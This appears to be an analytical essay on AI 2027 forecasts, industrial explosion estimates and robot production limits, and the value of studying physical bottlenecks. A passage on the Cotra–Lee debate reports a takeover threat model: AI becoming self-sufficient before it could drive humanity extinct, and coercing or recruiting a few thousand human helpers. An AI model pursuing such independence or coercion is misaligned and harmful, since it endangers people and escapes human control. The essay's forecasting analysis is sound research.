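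Marcus doubted in 2025 that agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year, and he may well have been right. But he also thought the scenario was too early by years, if not decades. If METR is right about Anthropic, agents took that first step less than a year later than the scenario predicted. Todd recalls that Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast about AI and mathematics as "pure fantasy", a dismissal that now looks like a bad mistake.

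### Can language models get there?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that people and animals learn how the physical world works from experience, and that a system trained mainly on text lacks this understanding and can't plan well without it. If he is right, more data and chips would improve language models but never bring them to human-level intelligence.

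Critics including LeCun said GPT-2 couldn't reason or show common sense, but later models overcame many of those limits within a few years. LeCun could still be right about human-level intelligence as a whole, but the loop requires less, because AI research takes place on computers and consists largely of code, mathematics and measurements. Even if language models need replacing, they might help researchers find the replacement.

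Automated researchers might lack originality. Patel observed that AI had proved impressive results in mathematics but had not invented a new way of thinking about problems, as group theory was. Greenblatt replied that AI already produces small new ideas and may work up to larger ones, and that the big ideas in machine learning are much shallower than those in mathematics. Patel wondered whether that would still be true by 2030, once researchers had found the easy ideas. An automated researcher that could only improve existing methods might produce a year of rapid progress and then stall.

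### A reasonable range

Here, an explosion means that AI drives at least three years of ordinary progress within one year, beginning before 2030. This is much less than AI 2027 describes. The table gives three defensible sets of beliefs.

| | Sceptical | Middle | Convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research before 2030 if nobody slows it down | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| No slowdown prevents this | 80% | 80% | 90% |
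| An explosion then begins before 2030 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| All three | 5% | 24% | 58% |

The sceptical reader gives weight to the Institute's panels and expects a shortage of computing power to limit the loop. The reader in the middle column moves Greenblatt's median slightly earlier because of METR's report, and uses Davidson's 60% probability of more than three years of progress in under one year. The convinced reader largely accepts Christiano's view of the next few years.

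The middle of this range puts the chance of an early explosion at about 25%, so "a small chance" describes only the sceptical end. A figure well below 5% would require near-certainty that either automation or the feedback loop will fail, even though most forecasts over the past year underestimated AI progress. A figure far above 60% would require great trust in one company's partly secret data and the assumption that neither governments nor AI companies will step in.

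## What would slow a superintelligence in the physical world?

In AI 2027, the software explosion is nearly over before most physical limits matter, because better algorithms run on chips the company already owns. AI 2027 estimates that in September 2027, Agent-4 still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as the human brain to do comparable work. Its successors can close much of that gap in the same data centres.

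Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the slower feedback loop imagined by sceptics who expect a shortage of computing power. In their view, AI would have to automate chip factories and much of the economy along the way, which would take decades. But if AI can keep improving through better software on existing chips, a superintelligence could exist while the world outside the data centre looks much as it does now.

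A superintelligence would need machines to act in the physical world. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, AI is designing robots at superhuman speed by February 2028, but people still have to buy equipment, assemble it and move it to where it is needed. To gain much power over the world, the AI needs an industrial explosion, which is self-reinforcing growth in physical production as automated factories build more automated factories.

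### The robot economy in AI 2027

In the scenario's special economic zones, America and China waive the usual red tape, and people who have lost their jobs come to work for very high pay. The AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new factories make equipment for more factories.

In *AI 2027*, the robots come from converted car plants. The ​scenario notes that America builds about a million cars a month, and estimates that a tenth of its car factories could make 100,000 robots a month. Output is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028 in the slowdown ending, and reaches that level by the end of that year in the race ending. These figures include self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines as well as humanoids. According to The American Spectator's *The Robot Revolution Is Nigh*, Tesla plans a small conversion of this kind at its Fremont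 plant, where robots will replace two car models, and its long-term goal is a million robots a year.

The precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times faster. American fighter production grew about 2.8-fold a year during the war. At that rate, going from 100,000 robots a month to a million would take 27 months. At five times that speed, it would take between five and six months. The slowdown ending allows about that long, but this estimate leaves out the time needed to convert the first factories.

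The fivefold figure is a guess. AI 2027 argues that a million superintelligences could tell every worker exactly which part to install while tracking every supplier's deliveries. This would greatly reduce delays caused by poor coordination, but would help less when a factory is waiting for a specialized machine that takes a year to build.

AI 2027 estimates that a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year, or faster if it could trade with the human economy. Its main evidence is a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. The factory itself probably weighs less than a million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in under a year.

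But a car factory assembles steel and parts made elsewhere. The steel mills, mines and parts factories would also have to double, and precision machinery is harder to make, per ton, than cars. The calculation suggests that a doubling time of about a year is possible, but it doesn't rule out two or three years.

### Forethought's three stages

AI 2027 largely agrees with the short account of industrial growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives a fuller treatment. It predicts that an industrial explosion would start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training finishes, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years.

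| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | One-time gain of about 10 times in output |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines under AI control | Number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that build larger things | Doubling in days or weeks |

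The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three guesses. AI could watch workers through cameras and advise them in real time, which might make the average worker twice as productive. Better planning might triple what firms produce, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. The manual workforce might double if office workers moved into manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. According to a later summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, the gain should come within a few years.

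This is probably too optimistic as an estimate of total output, because it leaves out machines and materials. Twice as many workers sharing the same machine tools would not make twice as many parts. Some of the top firms' advantage presumably also comes from better equipment, which advice can't replace.

Forethought bases its estimate for the robot stage mainly on comparing what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints "bn", but the figures are clearly trillions.) If all that output had been new factories and machines, it would have duplicated the existing ones in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could make this two to four times faster, so it estimates a year or less.

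It also estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover its $100,000 construction cost in five months. But if the number of robots doubled every five months, companies would need to build new factories within weeks, at enormous expense. Allowing for this lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one year.

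Both methods assume AI that can control a robot as well as a person controls their own body. Forethought also gives inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time, "on the order of a year" in its main text and "on the order of a few years" in its appendix. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Later doublings should be faster because products get cheaper as companies make more of them. If robots become half as expensive to build, the same factories can make twice as many. Forethought collected figures for other industries and concluded that the number of robots would probably have to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled, compared with three times for the economy as a whole.

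Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years if the growth rate stayed the same. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the same increase would take seven years.

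This curve becomes infinite after six years, so it has to fail at some point. titotal criticized the AI 2027 timelines model for using the same kind of curve. The data also come from industries whose costs fell over years or decades, and nobody knows whether costs would fall as far if production doubled in three months. Forethought adds that if some type of machine or building didn't get cheaper at a similar rate, it could delay all the others.

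The estimate for nanotechnology is based on biology, which shows how fast things can copy themselves. Smaller things are generally faster to build. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds floating duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that engineered organisms could multiply like flies, merge into larger biological robots, and build ordinary factories without relying on global supply chains.

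These examples show that very fast self-copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could soon design a machine that copies itself as fast as a fly and can also build a chip plant. Forethought treats days or weeks as an upper limit on speed and gives no date for this stage.

### A check against industrial statistics

Damon Binder, a physicist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar doubling time from government data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used input-output tables, which record what each American industry buys from the others. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore a ton of aluminium requires, and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. From these he calculated how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce itself using 2017 production methods.

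The economy would double about once a year. His more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives a doubling time of 14 months if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. Both figures allow for construction delays and poorer ores. If people consumed half of what the economy produced, it would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because building extra factories makes little sense without workers to staff them. We consume about four fifths of what we produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put much more into growth. It could also grow without new ideas, so the dispute over r, the rate at which research improves software, doesn't affect this calculation. That may be partly why Davidson and MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will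 AI transform the physical world?*, think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software.

However, the first doubling would take longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* explains that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal for rapid growth. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. There would be tens of millions of robots after about four years.

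AI 2027 assumes much faster growth than Binder's model. By early 2030, two years after its zones open, robots and factories have filled them and spread across large parts of the ocean. After two years in Binder's model, electricity generation has less than doubled. The scenario therefore depends on superintelligences inventing much better production methods almost immediately. Binder deliberately leaves such inventions out of his model, so he regards his figures as conservative.

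The objection from Amdahl's law also applies to the whole economy. In the model that the economists Jones and Tonetti use, tasks that stay slow limit total output, however fast the others become. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, displaced workers could all help with it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works if they can learn the remaining task quickly, as with carrying boxes, but it would take several years before most of them could help much with repairing the most advanced chipmaking machines.

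### How many robots could companies make by 2030?

In the Epoch AI study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from actual factories and parts. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited, and ask how many robots companies could be making three years later. They assume ordinary human managers and exclude robots that build robots.

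| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double, 2022–2025 | Clearly achievable yearly output by end of 2030 | Higher but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
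| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The six-month doubling for humanoids is limited evidence, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at past emergencies. When the Second World War began, yearly growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. America's synthetic rubber industry grew from almost nothing, but took four years to build even with wartime funding. The war in Ukraine raised growth in the production of small attack drones only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year.

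They conclude from the most comparable cases that a surge in demand multiplies yearly growth by about 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped output might then double every five to eight months, and output of more established types every 10 to 16 months. For humanoids, these growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The estimate in the table is lower because factories and parts would hold production back.

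A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an existing Western car plant takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoid robots a year, companies would need about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant, roughly 40,000 people to build the factories, and up to 120,000 to run them. This would be a large industry, but smaller than the car industry is today.

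Some parts are harder to get. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. World production of two kinds of reducer could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Production of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, could supply about 1.25 million. Cameras, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robots would barely affect demand.

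A reducer shortage probably wouldn't last. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, although good software can often make up for simple hardware.

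AI 2027 describes production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. If most of these were humanoids, production would exceed Epoch AI's plausible range two years early. But the world already makes about four times that many drones and wheeled robots, so the scenario is less extreme if many of its robots are simple machines.

### From a million robots to a billion

Suppose companies have already built a million humanoid robots that can do most manual work. A billion is 1,000 times as many, or almost exactly ten doublings.

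| Doubling time | Time to reach a billion | New robots needed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 410,000 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1 million |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 15 million |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 years | 1 million |

Reducers would run short first. Each humanoid in Epoch AI's design needs six planetary reducers, which are used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million a year. If the number of robots doubled every two years, they would need more than four fifths of this supply in the first year and more than all of it in the second. If it doubled every year, they would need twice the supply straight away. If it doubled every three months, they would need 30 times the supply within the first year, which is the most that Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could make by 2030.

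If manufacturers solved this problem, the next limits would be electricity and chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* assumes that a robot draws about one kilowatt and that an AI needs about 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain. A billion robots working continuously would need a terawatt of power and about 33 million servers with eight AI chips each. The servers would draw another 0.4 terawatts, bringing the total to about 40% of the electricity the world now generates. The chip estimate is much less certain, because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000.

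The table also assumes that robots don't wear out. If each one lasted only a year, then to double a stock of one million in that time, companies would have to build two million, half of them as replacements.

### Chips, ore, permits and slow experiments

Chip plants may be a more serious limit than reducers, even if they start to limit growth later. They need extremely precise equipment and take a long time to build. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* argued that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, perhaps by the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the machinery an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for the long construction time by starting more plants at once. But he had not studied the question in detail and admitted that his model might miss such a bottleneck within a larger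 industry.

Input-output tables measure industries in dollars, which is a real weakness because a machine that accounts for a thousandth of spending looks unimportant even if nothing works without it. One reader suggested that manufacturers could expand production of older kinds of chips much more easily than newer ones. How much that would help depends on whether robots can run well on the older chips.

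Minerals seem much less of a problem. Binder expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment per ton after several doublings of the economy, as the best ores run out. In his model, this adds only about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months, because mining is a small part of output.

Oil is the exception, because building enough machinery to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining reserves. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

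Permits could cause longer delays. Tesla's Shanghai plant was built in 168 days, much faster than is usual in the West, which suggests that much of the usual delay isn't physical. In AI 2027, governments remove this delay by waiving the rules inside special economic zones. Binder argues that they would have little choice, because a country that forbade the robots would soon have far less industry than a rival that allowed them. If production doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the rival four times as much. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, he still estimates roughly annual doubling under heavy regulation.

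The tables can't support this claim because it is about politics. A forum user who shared the same interview, by Moorhouse (2026), commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair. Rivalry makes a permanent worldwide ban hard to sustain, but governments could still delay construction for years, particularly if they feared the AI directing it.

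Some experiments are slow for reasons that neither governments nor robots can change. Adding AI researchers cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. More laboratories help when researchers can test 10,000 materials side by side, but they help much less when each experiment is slow and depends on the result of the previous one.

In AI 2027's account of mid-2028, new medicines appear every week, but they get through the American drug regulator at a speed that is unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow". Testing also delays robot designers, though less severely. They can wear out a joint faster by running it harder, but they may miss faults that appear only with age. AI 2027 assumes that good simulations and data from existing robots would greatly reduce the need for physical tests. Forethought is more cautious and thinks progress in some technologies might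 not speed up until an industrial explosion has supplied the equipment for experiments.

### When could AI run its own supply chain?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra defines this as AI and machines that could maintain themselves and keep growing even if every human died. That would take more than a large number of robots, because the machines would have to mine quartz, make chips, repair power stations and deal with whatever broke. Cotra thinks AI would need to become self-sufficient before it could drive humanity extinct.

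She thinks there is a more than 50% chance that it will happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has followed self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee's main reason is experience. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small robots delivered lunch along the pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable robots. In the example above, that matches a doubling time of one to two years, so the pace of production he expects isn't much slower than Forethought's,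 and he mainly doubts that the prototype is close.

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee points to problems with the bodies. He notes that human hands have a great many touch sensors and heal when cut, and that robots must be reliable, since one that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. Binder agrees with Cotra, noting that amputees can farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook, so an intelligent machine might not need very good hands. But this doesn't address Lee's point about repairs.

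They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Many other industries depend on similar knowledge.

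Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still working, because automating a chip plant is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that companies will try, but he questions how much they would gain from replacing staff, since he assumes that most routine work in chip plants is already automated.

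Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of less profitable jobs further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these without special training for each one. Her forecast therefore relies heavily on robots handling unfamiliar work, which today's robots do poorly.

Lee's thought experiment is most convincing for an AI that suddenly loses its human workers. An AI that planned ahead could keep people at work and learn from them, but on AI 2027's schedule it would have only about two and a half years to learn every essential job in mining, power and chipmaking.

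The most important threshold might come before full self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit the people it needed. She finds it plausible that millions of robots could manage with only thousands of human helpers. Lee disagrees because even if robots can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the other 1%, and the same is true of work in forests, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

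Lee and Cotra would both watch the number and quality of humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Lee says a rapid increase in useful, cheap and reliable robots would show that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor. Cotra would also track how much of the work in chip plants and power stations people still do. She thinks AI might avoid the problem by inventing tiny self-copying machines, partly based on biology. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to do without people, but he thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

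## Does even a small chance justify studying physical bottlenecks now?

Cotra and Lee differ by decades about when AI could run its own supply chain, partly because so few people have done the calculations. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that more people should. The essay gives the views of JS Denain and Anson Ho, who also worked on Epoch AI's studies of robot production and software progress. Epoch AI doesn't necessarily share those views.

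### The argument

Denain and Ho start from the common claim that a few years after AI takes over AI research, the world will have nanotechnology, spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, and swarms of solar collectors around the sun. Cotra, for example, has written that such technologies would probably arrive a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts inventing things.

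The claim combines two ideas. The first is that AI will become far better than human experts soon after it automates AI research. Denain and Ho find this quite plausible, because the bottlenecks they know of don't clearly look strong enough to prevent it. The second is that enough of these AIs could build almost anything within a couple of years. That would be true if a shortage of brilliant workers were the main limit on technological progress, but Denain and Ho don't know whether it is.

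From there they argue as follows:

1. Unless AI can do more or less anything, the date of a new technology depends on how hard it is to develop. A nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, whoever makes it.
2. People have thought hard about how capable AI may become, but hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular technologies would be.
3. An intelligence explosion might really happen, possibly within a few years.
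4. So a few people should work on the neglected question. Denain and Ho don't think everyone should.

The conclusion also needs a premise that they mostly leave unstated, which is that knowing the answers would help someone make a better decision.

They propose a three-step procedure:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, a machine that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them at a large fraction of the speed of light.
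2. Make assumptions about the AI. Each AI might, for instance, be able to replace a remote worker and need one H100, a widely used AI chip, to run. One could also specify how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Work out how many years, or what resources, such an AI would need to develop the technology.

### Three objections and the replies

Denain and Ho argue that most existing work measures something other than physical bottlenecks. Economists, for example, study how AI would affect GDP. Growth at ten times the usual rate would be like fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. But we can't tell from GDP whether AI could upload a brain or build a bioweapon, and measured growth could even fall during an obvious boom. Denain and Ho also consider comparisons with fast-breeding fruit flies weak evidence about AI.

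The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, which LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010) describes as designing a product to learn what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to make it. For example, Armstrong and Sandberg used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue from physics that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonize the whole reachable universe. Denain and Ho want similar work that adds explicit assumptions about AI, such as an army of AIs that match human ability and work at human speed, or a hundred times faster. The only public example they can think of is Binder's study of solar power.

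The next objection is that the future is too uncertain for such studies to help. Denain and Ho reply that exploratory engineering has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and calculated that liquid fuels could get a rocket into space but gunpowder couldn't. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early with his plan for three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator and relay signals around nearly the whole world. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes and that a list including failures might look far worse, although they think futurists' overall record isn't so bad. They also think their task is easier in some ways than ordinary forecasting, because it is more about showing that a plausible route exists than predicting when anyone will follow it.

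That last reply fits Tsiolkovsky better than it fits their own procedure. His equation showed that spaceflight was possible, but nobody could have used it to predict a wait of 41 years. Their procedure requires estimating how long a technology would take, which is much harder to get right.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change, rather than primarily as disagreements about the technologies themselves. If so, engineering studies won't settle these debates, but they could still separate the questions that depend on physical quantities, such as tons of copper, from those that depend on one's view of history.

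Finally, nobody knows how to model a superintelligence. Its abilities might be uneven in unpredictable ways, or it might do things that people would never think of. Denain and Ho suggest studying a minimum case, a billion AIs at the level of TED-AI, each able to match the best human experts at nearly any mental work. If these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones surely could too. If they probably couldn't, the study would still show which further abilities are in dispute. Economists reason similarly when they assume that AI merely matches people and conclude that the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year. Denain and Ho add that just a few people produced those influential analyses.

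### An example: ten times as much electricity

We can try the procedure on the harmless goal of raising the world's electricity supply tenfold. We assume that AI matches top human experts, runs in as many copies as the work requires, and controls enough robots to do all the physical labour. We also assume that governments grant land and permits at once, existing power stations keep running, and solar panels supply the rest of the electricity.

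The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 2.8% more than the year before, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The goal therefore requires another 286,000 TWh a year. At 2.8% annual growth, reaching it would take 83 years.

Solar power is growing much faster. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar produced 2,778 TWh in 2025, up 30% in a year. It would have to grow about 104-fold, which would take 18 years at 30% a year.

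New installations have grown less quickly, though. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) puts their growth at 93% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. The world installed an estimated 698 gigawatts of panels in 2025 and ended the year with nearly 3 terawatts (3,000 gigawatts). These figures are for output in full sun. Averaged over nights, clouds and winters, panels produced about 12% of that, so the goal requires around 270 terawatts of new panels. If installations kept growing at 16% a year, installing that many would take about 27 years.

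Factories could already make about one terawatt of panels a year. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives panels a life of about 20 years, so even with factories at full capacity, the total would level off near 20 terawatts and never reach the goal. In a growing number of countries, permits, grid connections and congested power lines now hold solar power back more than the price of panels does. AI that could do only office work might speed up the planning, but people would still have to lay the cables.

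Materials would be a problem too. A panel weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, about two thirds of it glass, according to the 2025 edition by Philipps and Warmuth. At 22% efficiency, 270 terawatts of panels would weigh 14 billion tonnes and cover 1.2 million square kilometres, about the area of South Africa. They would contain roughly 185 million tonnes of copper, almost a fifth of known reserves.

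Silver would run out much sooner. Solar manufacturers used 186.6 million ounces in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026). At the same amount per watt, the new panels would need about 72 billion ounces. That is about 65 times the total demand of 1.11 billion ounces that the Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) forecasts for 2026. Manufacturers would have to switch to copper or aluminium contacts. They have already begun to use less silver per watt, since their total use fell by 6% in 2025 while installations rose by 16%.

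Batteries look like less of an obstacle than one might expect. The world added about 250 gigawatt-hours of them in 2025, enough to move 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. Moving half of an extra 286,000 TWh would take nearly 1,600 times that capacity. But battery deployment grew by 46% in 2025, and if it kept growing at that rate, total installed capacity would be large enough in about 16 years, ignoring wear.

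The energy needed to make the panels sets another limit. Energy payback time is how long a panel takes to generate as much energy as its production used, and Philipps and Warmuth put it at about one year. The new panels would therefore cost about a year of their own future output, or nine years of the world's present electricity supply. Most of that energy would have to come from other new panels. If a share s of solar output goes into making panels, and payback takes T years, energy limits growth to

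growth rate = s / T.

If half of solar output went into making more panels, and the energy payback time were one year, solar power could grow at a continuous rate of 50% a year and reach the goal in about nine years. Diverting a tenth of today's electricity supply as well would cut this to seven. But the usual one-year figure is too short for an economy that runs on electricity, because it counts solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel that a power station would have burned to generate it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* gives a payback of about 1.6 years for such an economy, which would lengthen the nine years to about 15.

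Binder also estimates how fast a robot economy could grow if it ran on solar panels like today's and reinvested all its output. The whole economy would double every 17 months, so electricity could grow tenfold in about five years. With the slow start he found in Part 2, where generation takes four years to double, tenfold growth would take closer to eight years.

### A panel that lasts a year

Binder then drops the assumption that panels must last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only needs to last longer than it takes to replace itself. He designs a plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel, and contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line,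 the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days.

Including the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder estimates that this system could double every 16 days. Even if transport and other delays added 12 days to every link in the supply chain, his various designs would double in between about ten days and a month. If the film already supplied as much power as today's grid, it could finish the job in under two months. Starting from a thousandth of that, it would need about seven months.

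In this calculation, only energy limits growth. In Binder's model of the present economy, making energy free would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools would then hold growth back. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be harder still. Nobody yet makes this kind of perovskite panel on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but needs to last a year.

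Binder's figures also imply that an extra 33 terawatts of average output would use about half of known caesium and iodine reserves. Since the film lasts only a year, replacing it once would use most of the rest unless robots recycled the old film. Binder thinks that a design without caesium should be possible and that seawater could supply iodine at a higher price.

| Assumption | Years to a tenfold supply |
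|---|---|
| Total supply grows 2.8% a year | 83 |
| Solar installations grow 16% a year | 27 |
| Solar output grows 30% a year | 18 |
| Half of solar output goes into making ordinary panels | 9–15 |
| Robots do all the work, with ordinary panels | 5–8 |
| One-year film, with energy the only limit | Under 1 |

My best guess for the AI assumed here is five to eight years, with a small chance of much less. This estimate is less useful than knowing that people can now investigate the questions that determine whether a much shorter time is realistic. These include whether the film survives a year outdoors and how quickly robots could make machine tools.

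### When would a study be worth its cost?

A study is worth paying for if

p × q × V > C.

Here p is the chance that an explosion comes early enough for the study to matter, q is the chance that the study then improves a decision, V is the value of that improvement and C is the cost. Suppose C is $10 million, which would pay 40 researchers for a year at $250,000 each. Let V be $1 trillion, a little under 1% of a year's world output, and let p be 5%. The study then breaks even if q is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

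These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured q or V, and the answer depends heavily on both.

| Value of a better decision | Break-even q if p is 5% | Break-even q if p is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 0.4% |
| $1 billion | 20% | 4% |
| $100 million | Never breaks even | 40% |

Raising the probability of an early explosion from the sceptical end of the range to the middle lowers the break-even q fivefold, but reasonable people could disagree about V by a factor of a thousand. So the timing of an explosion, which gets most of the attention, affects the answer much less than whether anyone would use the results.

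Because q is the product of several chances, it can fall below the break-even value of 0.02%. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of finishing in time and a 20% chance of finding something surprising. There is then a 5% chance that an official with the power to act believes it, a 10% chance that the official changes a decision, and a 20% chance that the change helps. Multiplying these chances gives a q of 0.01%, so the study isn't worth its cost. If choosing the question with a government agency from the start raises the 5% to 50%, q rises to 0.1% and the study is worth five times its cost.

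The formula also leaves out the harm such research could do. A mistaken finding that nanotechnology is decades away could make a government complacent. An accurate study of how quickly AI could develop a bioweapon might help someone develop one. Some of the technologies Denain and Ho mention are, unlike solar panels, unsafe to publish on.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Many people rightly distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake. If a big enough stake can justify anything, such arguments can't guide action. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that, however little you believe him, the expected value favours handing it over.

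A 5% chance of an early explosion isn't tiny in this sense, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. The more worrying number is p times q, which is one in 100,000 at break-even in the trillion-dollar example. Only the size of V makes up for that. If someone replaced V with the value of every future generation, almost any study would look worthwhile under the formula, including very bad ones.

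Funders can protect themselves by not relying on a huge V, and should be suspicious of any proposal that passes only when V is in the trillions. If V is $10 billion, a study needs at least a 2% chance of improving a decision, which seems achievable if a particular agency has said in advance which result would change its plans.

### Other work, and later AI

The $10 million doesn't include the value of other work the same people could be doing. Forethought describes Binder as a senior researcher on a biosecurity and pandemic preparedness team, so spending a month on solar film may leave him a month less for that work.

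Suppose the best alternative is research on detecting deceptive AI, and that this too matters mainly if an explosion comes early. Then p is the same for both projects and cancels out. The choice depends only on which project has the larger q times V, so forecasting the date of an explosion doesn't help us choose between them.

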